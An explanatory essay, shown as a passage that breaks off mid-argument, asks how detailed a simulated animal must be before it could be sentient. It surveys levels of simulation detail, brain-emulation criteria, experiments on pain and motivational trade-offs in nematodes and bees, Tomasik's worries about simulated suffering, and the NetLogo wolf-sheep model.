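# How detailed a simulated animal must be before it could be sentient

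## What it means to simulate an animal in more or less detail

Computer simulations of animals, made for research, engineering and entertainment, vary widely in detail. A simulated fish may be one unit in a population count, a moving dot that follows a few rules, or a body with fins and muscles in simulated water. In principle, it could be a cell-by-cell copy of a real fish's nervous system. In many of these programs a predator eats the fish, and the question is what the program would have to contain for that to be bad for the fish.

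The least and most detailed simulations seem fairly easy to judge. If a program represents animals only as a population count, it is hard to find anything in the program that a drop in the count could be bad for. A complete and accurate copy of an animal's nervous system is a serious candidate for having experiences, at least for anyone who thinks a computer could have them. Nobody has built such a copy for any animal, and most of the difficulty is in judging simulations between these two extremes.

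### Sentience, valence and moral status

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch illustrates the idea with a child chasing a ball across a field. Physics can describe how both move, but only the child has a point of view and feels the run. Sentience in this sense requires very little intelligence, since an animal can be in pain without reflecting on the pain or judging that it has any. Birch concludes that a computer emulation of an animal's brain could be sentient without doing anything impressive.

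Philosophers call the positive or negative quality of an experience its valence. Some use "sentience" for any felt experience, with or without valence, as Peter Godfrey-Smith notes in *Boundaries of Consideration* (2023). In the narrower usage, which *Artificial Persons* (2026) also follows, "consciousness" means that there is something it is like to be the creature, and "sentience" means that it has states that feel good or bad to it.

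A being has moral status when it matters morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal, which has moral status if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering for its own sake, regardless of the consequences for others. A studio that removes a fish's death from a game because players find it upsetting does so for the players' sake. The studio would owe the fish something only if the fish had moral status.

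Philosophers disagree about whether a being needs valenced experience, such as pleasure or pain, to have moral status. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that if a being can't suffer or enjoy anything, there is nothing to take into account. David Chalmers disagrees in *Reality+*. He imagines a "philosophical Vulcan" that consciously perceives, thinks and pursues goals but never feels pleasure or pain. He says it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work, and concludes that consciousness is enough for moral status. A simulated fish that consciously saw a predator approaching but felt no fear or pain would therefore have some moral status on Chalmers's view but none on Singer's. Both would agree that the predator's bite could hurt the fish only if the fish had valenced experience.

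Whether real fish are sentient is contested. Birch thinks the evidence that they are is strong, and he counts all adult vertebrates as sentience candidates, his term for systems whose sentience is a realistic possibility that policy should not ignore. But he also thinks the uncertainty is real, and he objects to calling doubters "sentience deniers". Doubts about whether real fish are sentient also apply to a simulated fish, and simulation raises further doubts.

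### Five levels of detail

*Population equations* are the least detailed way to simulate animals. In the predator–prey model that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra devised in the 1920s, the number of fish N changes at the rate dN/dt = rN − aNP, where P is the number of predators, r is the rate at which the fish breed and a measures how often a predator catches one. The term aNP is the rate at which predators eat fish. The model doesn't represent individual fish, so N can take a value like 412.7, and nothing in the model determines which fish died.

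A simulation with *rule-based agents* tracks each animal separately and moves it by simple rules. Modellers call this an agent-based model. In Craig Reynolds's 1987 program Boids, each animal steers away from neighbours that are too close, matches their heading and moves towards the middle of the group. These rules produce lifelike flocks and schools. Each simulated animal consists of a position and a velocity, plus any other variables the programmer has added, such as a number labelled "hunger".

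The third level is *physical bodies with trained controllers*. The modeller builds a body with mass, joints and muscles or motors, and trains an artificial neural network to move it. The training is often reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when a higher numerical reward follows them. The network does not copy the animal's circuits. NeuroMechFly, a detailed mechanical model of the fruit fly, belongs roughly at this level. Maximilian Schons wrote in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* in October 2025 that its walking, grooming and visually guided flight came from a blend of biologically inspired control methods, and that connecting it to model neurons was still only planned.

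*Connectome-based point-neuron models* start instead from a connectome, a wiring diagram of an animal's nervous system that lists its neurons and the synapses between them. The modeller represents each neuron as a point neuron, a unit with one electrical state that sums its inputs and fires at a threshold, and connects the units according to the diagram. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published such a model with more than 127,000 fruit fly neurons, and checked it against known feeding and grooming circuits in living flies.

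*Biophysical emulations*, the most detailed of the five, also represent the shape of neurons, the ion channels in their membranes or their chemistry. OpenWorm, a project to model the nematode *C. elegans*, aims for this level of detail.

A higher level on the list does not always include the ones below it. NeuroMechFly has a finely modelled body but no real brain. Shiu's model, which has most of a brain's wiring, lacks a body, as does a model of about 52,000 neurons in part of the mouse visual cortex, which also leaves out most of the brain. The zebrafish model simZFish combines a simple neural network with body mechanics and a virtual visual system, so it is moderately detailed in several respects. A simulated fish at the third level might thrash in a predator's jaws with great physical accuracy, but the thrashing would come from a network that had learned to score points. In a model at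 the fourth level, injury signals could run through the right circuits without any simulated body.

### Simulation and emulation

The five levels describe what modellers build. The distinction between simulation and emulation concerns why a model behaves as it does, and goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap for copying human brains into software. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes, at some suitable level of description. Computer scientists already used "emulation" this way for software that reproduces the workings of an old machine so that its programs will run on a new one.

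Sandberg and Bostrom also give a strict definition of simulation and emulation. An animal has an internal state x(t), which changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I stands for the inputs, and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). The model has a state X(t), a rule of change F and an output function G. It simulates the animal if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the animal if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken literally, this is too strict for brains, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference at the start grows until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's error be smaller than the noise already present in the brain.

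*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, adopts the distinction and illustrates it with a large language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

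The same would be true of a fish program trained on film of fish fleeing from predators. It might flee very well, but if it were hooked in the lip and the film had shown no hooks, its next movement would come from the statistics of the film, with nothing in the program that corresponds to a fish's injury signals. This is a reason to distrust behaviour as evidence of what goes on inside, but it doesn't show that only emulations could feel. A simulation has internal causes too, and the definition leaves open whether those causes could amount to an experience unlike a fish's.

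An emulation reproduces a system at a chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels for brains, from high-level information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. Whether a coarser level is enough depends on what they call scale separation, which means that behavior at one scale doesn't depend on the exact details at smaller scales. A computer's logic operations don't depend on the exact currents in its circuits, so a programmer can emulate the machine bit by bit without simulating the electronics. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation because small eddies keep altering the large ones. If brains lacked it at every scale, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

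In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, experts on the human brain leaned towards levels four to six, which run from networks of spiking neurons, through ion channels and membrane voltages, to concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites. Two participants thought that states or arrangements of protein complexes might be necessary, at least at first. The experts were judging what it takes to reproduce the working of a brain, and the workshop had deliberately set aside philosophy of mind and ethics, so we can't infer from their answers at what level of detail a copy would have to match the original in order to feel.

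### The dimensions of detail and the minimal brain emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues replace the single list of levels with seven dimensions that a modeller can set separately. They also define a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model must have for them to call it an emulation. The summary of requirements in the last column comes from the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

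| Dimension | Coarsest | Finest | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial connections | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body | Approximately all neurons |
| Cell types | One type of neuron | Diverse types, possibly with non-neuronal cells | Diversity of cell types |
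| Plasticity | Fixed connections | Full change, with growth and pruning | Not on the list |
| Neuron model | Units that do not spike | Neurons divided into compartments | At least point neurons |
| Neuromodulation | None | Interacting systems with feedback | Not on the list |
| Time resolution | No time, or only "before" and "after" | Microseconds or faster | Timescale of neuronal spiking |

A minimal brain emulation does not need plasticity, the capacity of connections to change, on which much learning depends. It also does not need neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine alter how whole groups of neurons respond. A model could qualify without learning anything or having a body. Schons requires much more of what he calls a "biologically faithful" emulation, which must have full plasticity, interacting modulators, neurons with several compartments, non-neuronal cells and a virtual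 body. By his account, no existing brain model is fully accurate in this way.

Since point neurons suffice for the minimum, the line between simulation and emulation is not the same as the line between the fourth and fifth levels. A connectome-based point-neuron model may fall on either side of it. In the report, a model covers the "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons. On the website, the figure is 95 percent, across 95 percent of the brain's volume. An adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, so Shiu's model, with 127,000, includes roughly 91 percent, which meets the report's threshold but not the website's. Such cut-offs are fine for their purpose, which was to give engineers a usable definition, but it would be odd if a fly's capacity to suffer depended on the difference between them.

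Zanichelli and colleagues stress that an emulation can meet the minimum without being accurate. They define faithfulness separately, as how well the model's predictions match measurements from the animal. They also rate behaviour on its own scales, which cover the complexity of what the model does, how well it handles situations unlike those that shaped it, and the timescale over which it learns. A large language model can score well on behaviour with almost no biology in it, and a minimal emulation of a fish could have the right wiring but swim badly. The team rated existing brain models on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them.

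These scales are meant for people who want to reproduce a brain's dynamics, and the report deliberately leaves out consciousness and ethics. A feature that engineers can omit may still be necessary for an animal to feel. Even for reproducing dynamics, Zanichelli and colleagues describe which biological details a faithful emulation needs as a central, unresolved question. The unknowns include glial cells (the non-neuronal cells of the brain) and neuromodulators.

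The question may become practical soon. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance*, a short summary from the same project, estimates that animals with fewer than a million neurons could be emulated this decade, for low hundreds of millions of dollars each. That would include the copied fish of the opening example, since a zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons.

### Tomasik's worry about virtual wildlife

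The concern that simulated animals might suffer is older than any of these fly models. Brian Tomasik raised it in *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (2009, last revised in 2020). The essay is mainly about the misery of real wild animals, most of which die very young. Tomasik fears that future people will multiply this misery by carrying life to other planets or by running simulations accurate enough that the animals in them consciously suffer. Researchers already run models of natural selection, and he also thinks someone will eventually add enough artificial intelligence to these for the organisms to feel their injuries and deaths.

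Making a simulation more accurate moves it towards the levels of connectome-based models and biophysical emulations, while adding artificial intelligence to an evolutionary model moves it towards the level of trained controllers, whose internal workings may not resemble those of any real animal.

A later essay, *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011), suggests that a civilization with vast computing power might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets, and that its programs would then contain enormous numbers of young animals that die soon after birth. Tomasik gives far more moral weight to a fine-grained future simulation of warfare than to the crude battles that the computer opponent in the strategy game *Total War: Rome II* simulates while planning its moves.

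Tomasik (2014) imagines descendants of nature lovers who build virtual landscapes and, for realism, give the wild animals in them lifelike digital brains. These animals would suffer when others ate them. Even a virtual living room might contain an insect that flies into a hot lamp. He writes that the monsters of future games "may be as computationally sophisticated, and hence as sentient" as wild animals are today.

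The passage's prediction that someone will want simulated animals with that much inside them depends on what simulators need the animals for. Its inference, marked by "hence", depends on what sophistication means. A trained controller could perform more calculations per second than a model of an insect's brain and share none of the brain's organisation. The controller would be more sophisticated if sophistication means the amount or difficulty of the computation. But if it means having the kinds of processes that produce pain in a real animal, the controller may have none of them, and to check, one would first have to know which processes those are.

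## Evidence that real worms and insects feel anything

If the nematode *C. elegans* feels nothing, we have no reason to expect even a perfect simulation of it to feel anything. If the worm does feel something, 302 neurons can be enough, and anyone who thinks a computer could have experiences should not dismiss a simulation just for being that small. The same reasoning applies to the fruit fly. Neither animal can report what it feels, so the evidence has to come from its behaviour and the neural wiring that produces it.

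### How worms respond to heat and electric shock

*C. elegans* detects harm. In *Behavioral response of Caenorhabditis elegans to localized thermal stimuli*, Mohammadi, Rodgers and colleagues (2013) fired brief infrared laser pulses at 442 worms, with each pulse heating about a fifth of the body. Worms heated at the head backed away, and worms heated at the tail sped forwards. Worms heated in the middle might reverse, advance or pause, and moving the beam by 80 micrometres changed the odds. Stronger pulses to the head brought faster reactions and turned the worms more directly away from the heat. When the team destroyed one pair of sensory neurons, called PVD, the responses at the midbody and tail largely disappeared.

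Nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli, isn't the same as pain. Birch compares nociceptors, the cells that do the detecting, to the light-sensitive cells in an eye. An animal needs such cells to see, but having them is poor evidence that it consciously sees anything.

The worm's escape from heat isn't a fixed reflex either. Thapliyal, Gopinath and Glauser (2026), in *Starvation transforms signal encoding in C. elegans thermoresponsive neurons*, found that worms still reliably backed away from heat after an hour without food but had almost stopped doing so after six hours. They traced this to changes in how a pair of heat-sensitive neurons encodes and passes on its signals. That explanation doesn't require hungry worms to feel the heat less.

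Electric shock has a longer-lasting effect. Tee, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response*, put worms on a small patch of food and passed alternating current through the agar, testing 32 to 46 worms in most conditions. At 30 volts the worms' speed rose from about 0.1 to between 0.2 and 0.3 millimetres per second, and they left the food. After a five-second shock they stayed fast for about a minute and a half. At 75 volts most of them slowed down during the shock and then sped up when it stopped, in some conditions for more than two minutes. Worms on a plate completely covered in food sped up just as much, so losing food did not cause the increase in speed.

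Tee and colleagues compare these results with four hallmarks of emotional states that the neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs proposed for any species: the state outlasts its cause, grows with the strength of the stimulus, has a valence, and carries over to the animal's responses to other things. Tee's group concludes that the response may be "a form of emotion, akin to fear". The evidence for persistence is good. The evidence for valence is that shocked worms ignored food, which shows that the shock affected their movement more than the food did.

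Worm researchers often use "valence" in a behavioural sense. *cGMP signaling regulates context-dependent sensory valence in C. elegans* (Frausto, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) defines it as whether a chemical cue attracts or repels the worm. Carbon dioxide repels well-fed worms and attracts starved ones, so its valence changes with hunger. The experiment wasn't designed to answer whether the gas ever feels good or bad to a worm.

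*Deconstructing a behavioral state*, a June 2026 preprint by Baskoylu, Kundra and colleagues, examines a lasting state of this kind. It found that the effects of unpleasant stimuli add up over minutes, so that more stimuli produce a stronger change in behaviour. Whole-brain imaging identified several neurons that keep a running total over periods from seconds to minutes. These neurons work in parallel, and different ones control different parts of the state, such as the worm's speed or its readiness to react to the next stimulus. A single central state driving everything would have fit the fear interpretation better, but human fear also has parts that can occur separately, so this is only weak evidence against that interpretation.

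### Crossing a barrier to reach food

Researchers looking for pain tend to give more weight to motivational trade-offs, in which an animal tolerates something harmful to get a reward. A simple withdrawal reflex would occur regardless of the reward, so an animal that accepts more harm for a better reward must somehow be combining information about both.

In *Neural architecture of hunger-dependent multisensory decision making in C. elegans*, Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016) tested whether worms would cross a dangerous barrier to reach the smell of food. They put ten worms on a plate without food, inside a one-centimetre ring of concentrated fructose solution, which draws water out of a worm and can kill it. They placed two drops of diacetyl, which smells like food to a worm, outside the ring and counted how many worms had left after 15 minutes. With a two-molar solution, about 30 percent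 of the worms crossed without the odour and 80 percent with it. Mutants without the diacetyl receptor showed no such increase. A three-molar ring held nearly all the worms in, with or without the odour, unless they were hungry. More crossed after an hour without food, and still more after five hours.

Price, Braco and colleagues (2026), in *Metabolic state modulates risky foraging behavior*, repeated the assay with a three-molar ring and found that 30 minutes without food was enough to increase crossing. The effect was larger after three hours than after one. Worms with a defective insulin-like receptor did not adjust normally to hunger. Worms therefore seem to make this trade-off reliably, and biologists can now explain much of it cell by cell.

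According to Ghosh and colleagues, a pair of sensory neurons called ASH detects the barrier. Another pair, RIM, releases a chemical called tyramine, which makes ASH more sensitive. Hunger suppresses this feedback, so the barrier produces a weaker signal in a hungry worm. Mutants that couldn't make tyramine, or that lacked the right receptor for it, crossed the three-molar ring to reach the odour even when well fed. *GABAergic motor neurons bias locomotor decision-making in C. elegans* reports the same conflict between danger and food further along the neural pathway. A puff of repellent glycerol excited AVA, a neuron that drives the worm backwards, but AVA's voltage changed much less when the food odour diacetyl was present.

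Ghosh and colleagues liken the feedback from RIM to the "top-down" control by which higher areas of a mammal's brain adjust what its senses register. The comparison is fair as a description of how the signals flow, but it is less clear that the similarity is evidence of experience, since a thermostat also adjusts one signal in response to another.

### The circuit that would have to carry the experience

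In *What if worms were sentient?*, Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023) assume for the sake of argument that the worm is sentient and that its trade-offs are evidence of this, then ask which neurons would have to be responsible. Their example is the worm's response to octanol, an odour that repels it. A feeding worm quickly stops and backs away from dilute octanol, while a hungry worm takes longer to do so.

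Earlier experimenters had destroyed, silenced or artificially activated many of the neurons involved. Worms without ASH sensory neurons ignored dilute octanol whether or not they were hungry. Hungry worms without an interneuron called AIB backed away as fast as well-fed ones. Worms with AVA silenced couldn't reverse at all. Zalucki and colleagues use results like these to reconstruct a path that starts at ASH and another type of sensory neuron, AWC, and runs through AIB, RIM and AVA to the motor neurons. They argue that this circuit is necessary and sufficient for the trade-off. If the trade-off showed that the worm was having an experience, the experience would have to arise in these few cells.

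Zalucki and colleagues then compare the circuit with parts of the human nervous system. Its layered arrangement resembles those of the spinal stretch reflex, the retina, and the primary visual cortex. They argue that none of these produces experience by itself. A spinal cord cut off from the brain feels nothing, and electrical stimulation further along the visual pathway can make people see flashes without any input from the retina. They therefore reject the idea that a trade-off is sufficient evidence of experience, since circuits of this general kind operate in humans without it.

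I think that much of the argument succeeds, but it doesn't show that worms feel nothing.

The circuit is what the worm needs for this one behaviour, but an experience could depend on wider activity in its nervous system. In humans, the circuit that pulls a hand off a hot pan doesn't include the parts of the brain that make the burn hurt. The comparison of layouts is also coarse. Zalucki and colleagues note that the retina has fewer feedback connections than the worm's circuit and that the visual cortex has relatively more.

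They also ask what is left for experience to explain once we know the circuit behind a behaviour. A complete wiring diagram of human pain behaviour would raise the same question, and nobody would conclude from it that people don't feel pain.

### When a trade-off is evidence of feeling

Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, accept that the worm's trade-offs are poor evidence but still want to use trade-offs as a test of sentience. They think the strength of the evidence depends on the mechanism behind the trade-off. Some parasitic wasps, for example, balance laying eggs in one patch against looking for a better one. They seem to follow a built-in rule that sets their chance of leaving by the number of hosts they have met, and the rule works without the wasp feeling that a patch is good or bad.

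Brown and Birch list seven mechanisms that could produce a trade-off, without claiming that the list is complete or that an animal uses only one.

| Mechanism | How the animal settles the conflict | Involves sentience? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | It explicitly considers its feelings along with other information | Yes |
| Automatic affective competition | It feels, imagines or remembers several good and bad things at once, and their relative strength decides | Yes |
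| Attention capture | Signals compete to become conscious, and the one felt experience that results drives action | Yes |
| Affectively learned habits | Past pleasures and pains have shaped the choice, which need not feel like anything now | Yes |
| Unconscious capture | Unfelt states suppress one another | No |
| Unconsciously learned habits | An unfelt reward signal has shaped the choice | No |
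| Fixed decision rule | Evolution has built in a rule that balances costs and benefits | No |

Some researchers use the worm as an example of unconscious capture. In some of its decisions, two sensory neurons feed one interneuron, which in effect adds up the signals for and against going forward. Nothing suggests that the worm represents the food itself rather than just reacting to the odour. Hermit crabs make more complex decisions. A crab that gets an electric shock inside its shell is less likely to leave if the shell is a good one, and it judges the shell using sight, touch and memory.

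Brown and Birch consider a trade-off better evidence of sentience when the animal weighs risks and opportunities in advance, combines information from several senses or different times, and represents things in the world around it. They also count interactions with attention and memory. They judge that the trade-offs found in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some of these features, and that those found in nematodes have none.

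Even a sophisticated trade-off is not strong evidence of feeling by itself. Brown and Birch point out that it is unclear whether anyone has tested if people can make trade-offs just as well without conscious feeling. Pain can also interfere with careful choice, because it draws attention and makes people overvalue immediate relief. They suggest an experiment based on this: if felt pain draws an animal's attention more than remembered pain does, a bee standing on a hot surface might need more sugar to stay there than to choose the same spot from memory.

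### Bumblebees at heated feeders

In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (2022), Gibbons, Versace and colleagues let 41 bumblebees, one at a time, into an arena with four feeders. Two feeders always held a 40 percent sugar solution. The other two were a different colour and held 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, depending on the group. All the feeders started at room temperature, and then the team heated the two that always held 40 percent to 55 °C.

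When all four feeders held the same solution, heating two of them cut their share of feeding from half to about 30 percent. The bees used the hot feeders more when the cool ones held weaker solutions. The sweetness of the alternative made more difference when the feeders with 40 percent solution were hot than when they were cool. This is the key statistical result, and with 32 bees and a p-value of 0.039, the evidence for it is decent but not overwhelming.

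The bees also seemed to choose before they could sense the heat or the sugar. On average, they landed on feeders without feeding 2.45 times in their first trip and 1.09 times in their last, which suggests they had learned to choose by colour or position. Brown and Birch describe a follow-up with only ten bees, in which the bees kept to the same pattern when the feeders were empty.

The main difference from the worm is that a bee approaching a coloured feeder has to rely on what it has learned, whereas the worm's barrier circuit responds to chemicals already reaching its sensory neurons. Gibbons and colleagues infer that the bee's brain must be involved, and call the result consistent with pain but not proof of it. Learning doesn't settle the matter, because an unfelt reward signal could also have taught the bees which colours to prefer, as in the sixth row of the table.

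### Injury, play and mood in insects

Entomologists used to cite the behavior of injured insects as evidence that insects don't feel pain. Birch collects some of their observations: a dragonfly eating its own severed abdomen, a locust feeding while a mantis ate it, and insects putting full weight on a crushed foot. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* (2017) noted that nobody had reported prolonged grooming directed at an injury. In 2024, Gibbons and colleagues touched bumblebees on one antenna with a hot probe, and the bees groomed that antenna more than the other.

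The older observations are striking but don't rule out feeling. Birch suggests that clusters of neurons in an insect's body might handle injuries locally while its brain evaluates other risks and rewards. Even the entomologist V. B. Wigglesworth, who reported in 1980 that caterpillars barely react to a nip with forceps, was sure that insects could feel pain from the right stimulus, such as heat.

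There is also some evidence of positive states. In 2022 Hiruni Samadi Galpayage Dona and colleagues found that bumblebees repeatedly rolled small wooden balls without a food reward, and later preferred a chamber whose colour they associated with the balls. The researchers called this play. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, a review from September 2026, lists play among the behaviours that researchers associate with emotion in vertebrates, but warns that emotional behaviour is often hard to tell from behaviour with other causes.

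Researchers use judgement bias tests to study moods in animals. For example, they train an animal to expect a reward after a green signal and a punishment after a blue one, then show it a colour in between. If stress makes the animal less likely to respond as if a reward were coming, it has a "pessimistic" bias. Experimenters have repeatedly found judgement biases in bees and fruit flies. Some biologists regard the test as a gold standard for moods in animals, while others take its success in insects as a reason to doubt that it measures anything conscious.

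*Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, the newest insect study here (November 2026), is similarly cautious. It uses an open-field test, which records how an animal moves around an empty arena and which researchers also use to study anxiety in rodents. The study presents its evidence as bearing on "emotion primitives", basic brain and body states that may underlie emotions across species. It describes the question of whether animals have conscious feelings as difficult to test.

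Learning is another line of evidence. Fruit flies can learn from a single trial to avoid an odour paired with electric shock, and still avoid it a day later, according to *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*. Even very simple nervous systems can form associations of this kind. Trace conditioning is more interesting because the animal has to connect two events separated by a gap, and in people this seems to go with awareness of the connection. Birch describes a 2022 experiment in which flies showed trace conditioning with a visual signal. A distraction during the gap disrupted the learning, suggesting that it depended on something like attention. However, the flies did not show the precise timing that mammals show in the standard version of the test.

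### The argument from the insect midbrain

In 2016, Andrew Barron and Colin Klein made a different kind of argument, based on what the insect brain does as a whole. They drew on the neuroscientist Björn Merker's theory of vertebrate experience. In this theory, the midbrain and some connected structures combine sensory information with information about the body's movements and needs. This system models the moving animal in space and ranks its needs so that it can act on the most urgent. Merker proposed that such a system is enough for experiences that feel good or bad. Barron and Klein argue that the central complex, a structure in the middle of the insect brain, performs the same function.

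Birch points out that their conclusion also needs the premise that the vertebrate system produces experience because of the general kind of computation it performs, not because of its exact algorithms or the way neurons carry them out. Many people doubt this premise. If it is true, simulations might need less detail, since a program could perform the right general computation without copying every neuron.

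Zalucki and colleagues dispute the claim that the midbrain is enough. They cite patients with damage to the visual pathway to the cortex who lose sight in half of their visual field, although the route through the midbrain is intact. This is good evidence that the midbrain route doesn't give people conscious sight, but weaker evidence about whether an animal that never had a cortex could feel hunger or pain.

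Barron and Klein exclude *C. elegans*, arguing that it searches by following local cues and has no integrated model of its surroundings. Zalucki and colleagues reply that worms can learn to find food in a T-shaped maze, using touch and the position of their own bodies, and continue to do so after the food cues are gone. They say worms should therefore qualify by Barron and Klein's standard. But a worm could pass the maze test by learning which way to turn after a certain touch, which doesn't require a map.

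### Birch's categories and the disagreement about them

Birch's categories are meant to guide decisions before such disputes are settled. To be a sentience candidate, a system must have a realistic possibility of being sentient, and the evidence must be rich enough for people to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. An *investigation priority* falls short of this, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

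Birch counts all adult insects as sentience candidates. For bees and fruit flies, he relies on combined evidence from behaviour, learning and brain structure. Most other insects have never taken the relevant tests, but they all have a central complex. Birch accepts all fish as candidates partly because they share midbrain structures, so he thinks treating insects differently would be a double standard. He admits that the judgement is delicate and that another panel of experts might reasonably accept only bees and fruit flies for now.

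Birch classes insect larvae as investigation priorities because their central complex is not fully developed. If Birch is right, a faithful copy of a fruit fly larva would start with a weaker case for sentience than one of an adult fly.

Some philosophers doubt that this evidence should change how we treat insects. Peter Carruthers grants that invertebrates have beliefs, desires and simple plans, but wrote in 2007 that it was "a fixed point" for him that they make no direct moral claims on us. Birch replies that his own fixed point is the duty not to cause gratuitous suffering to any sentient being. Their disagreement is about ethics, so more experiments on bees wouldn't resolve it.

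Nematodes are also investigation priorities for Birch. He thinks no nervous system is known to be too small for sentience, and he wouldn't find it absurd if worms turned out to be sentient. But he doesn't count the worm's trade-offs as evidence, because hunger seems to act too directly on its threat detection. The philosopher Liz Irvine disagrees, arguing that *C. elegans* meets many of the criteria for pain that Birch and his colleagues proposed. Zalucki and colleagues count five out of eight, though they think this result discredits the criteria. Birch thinks the worm clearly meets only one, which is having nociceptors.

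Much of the difference comes from how generously one reads the criteria, especially the one about trade-offs. Irvine, too, thinks some trade-offs are better evidence than others, and she gives particular importance to learning about places. Brown and Birch allow that worms may have a form of this ability. If worms could weigh a remembered danger in one place against remembered food in another, as bees seem to do with feeders, Birch's main reason for ranking them below insects would be much weaker.

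## Rule-based animals in ecological models and games

Ecologists and game designers use simulated animals far simpler than a worm. When a worm decides whether to cross a ring of fructose, its hunger changes how strongly its neurons react to the danger, but in one widely copied ecological model, a starving sheep behaves exactly like a well-fed one. The model is short enough to read in full, so we can list everything a coarse simulated animal contains and ask whether any of it could matter to the animal.

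### One sheep, step by step

*Wolf Sheep Predation* is a sample model that comes with NetLogo, a program for building agent-based models. Wolves and sheep wander at random over patches of grass. They lose energy by walking, regain it by eating, and die when it runs out. Jason Stark prepared a shorter version for biology classes, *Wolf Sheep Predation Simple*, in 2025.

In Stark's version a sheep has a position, a direction, an energy E and a few display settings such as its colour. At each time step it turns by a random angle of less than 50 degrees and moves one unit forward. The program then updates its energy:

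E(t+1) = E(t) − 1 + 4g(t)

Here g(t) is 1 if the sheep has landed on a green patch and 0 if the patch is brown. Eating turns a green patch brown until the grass grows back. If E is now below zero, the program deletes the sheep. Otherwise it draws a random number between 0 and 100, and if the number is below 4, the sheep reproduces and gives half its energy to the lamb.

Suppose a sheep starts with two units of energy.

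| Step | Patch | Energy | Random draw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brown | 2 − 1 = 1 | 61 | The sheep walks on |
| 2 | Brown | 1 − 1 = 0 | 18 | It survives, because 0 is not below zero |
| 3 | Green | 0 − 1 + 4 = 3 | 77 | It eats, and the patch turns brown |
| 4 | Brown | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2.7 | It reproduces, leaving parent and lamb with 1 each |
| 5 | Brown | 1 − 1 = 0 | 45 | It survives again |
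| 6 | Brown | 0 − 1 = −1 | None | The program deletes it |

The wolves move after the sheep have moved, and if a wolf lands on a patch with sheep, the program deletes one of those sheep at random and adds 20 to the wolf's energy. A sheep can't detect wolves, and it can detect grass only when standing on it. Its energy affects when the program deletes it, but not where it goes or whether it reproduces.

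With a little more code, the sheep look much more alive because they appear to flee from wolves. In Mesa's *Wolf-Sheep Predation Model*, a Python version of the same model, a sheep checks the neighbouring cells, rules out any that contain a wolf, and moves to one with grown grass if it can. If every neighbouring cell contains a wolf, the sheep stays put. The program has no variable for fear, and checking for wolves changes only where the sheep goes next, so a surrounded sheep can have the same stored values as one with no wolves nearby.

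### The same cycles without individuals

The Lotka–Volterra equations describe the same ecosystem without representing individual animals. The prey equation is the one given earlier, dN/dt = rN − aNP, with N now the number of sheep and P the number of wolves. The wolf equation is dP/dt = abNP − mP, where b is the number of new wolves per sheep eaten and m is the wolves' death rate.

Sheep increase while the number of wolves, P, is below r/a, and wolves increase while the number of sheep, N, is above m/(ab). When sheep are plentiful, the wolves multiply until there are more than r/a of them, and the sheep begin to decline. Once the sheep fall below m/(ab), the wolves decline too, until there are few enough for the sheep to recover. Wilensky (2005), who also created the original wolf-sheep model, built a NetLogo version of these equations.

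According to NetLogo, the agent-based model with grass is generally stable and resembles the Lotka–Volterra cycles more closely than the version without grass, which tends to end in extinction. The equations and the agent-based model give different results when populations are small. In the equations, a population can fall to 0.3 of a wolf and then recover, so they underestimate extinctions.

A program that models a sheep population with equations, with no individual sheep, can produce much the same population cycles as a program that simulates a hundred sheep. The cycles are therefore not evidence that any sheep suffered. But the comparison also doesn't show that the sheep in the agent-based program feel nothing. Ecologists use the same kind of equations to describe real animals, and whether a real hare feels anything doesn't depend on how well an equation predicts the number of hares.

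The agent-based model adds a separate record for each sheep. Unlike the number N, this record gives the program something that a wolf's arrival could be bad for. But a warehouse database also has a separate record for each item, so the content of the records must matter.

Brian Tomasik also gives little weight to individual records. In an essay about video-game characters on his website, Reducing Suffering, he discusses the 2013 version of the city-building game SimCity, which simulates each resident separately, whereas earlier versions relied on simple formulas. He thinks a single resident may be little more complicated than a water molecule moving through a tree. He finds it more plausible that the city as a whole is very slightly sentient, because it measures its own welfare and alerts the player when something goes wrong. On this view, a model that replaces individuals with totals could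 still matter morally.

### Tomasik's argument about game characters

The essay's main claim is that the difference between game characters and animals is "a matter of degree rather than kind". The argument has roughly five steps:

1. Animals and game characters both consist of simple physical operations, none of which feels anything by itself.
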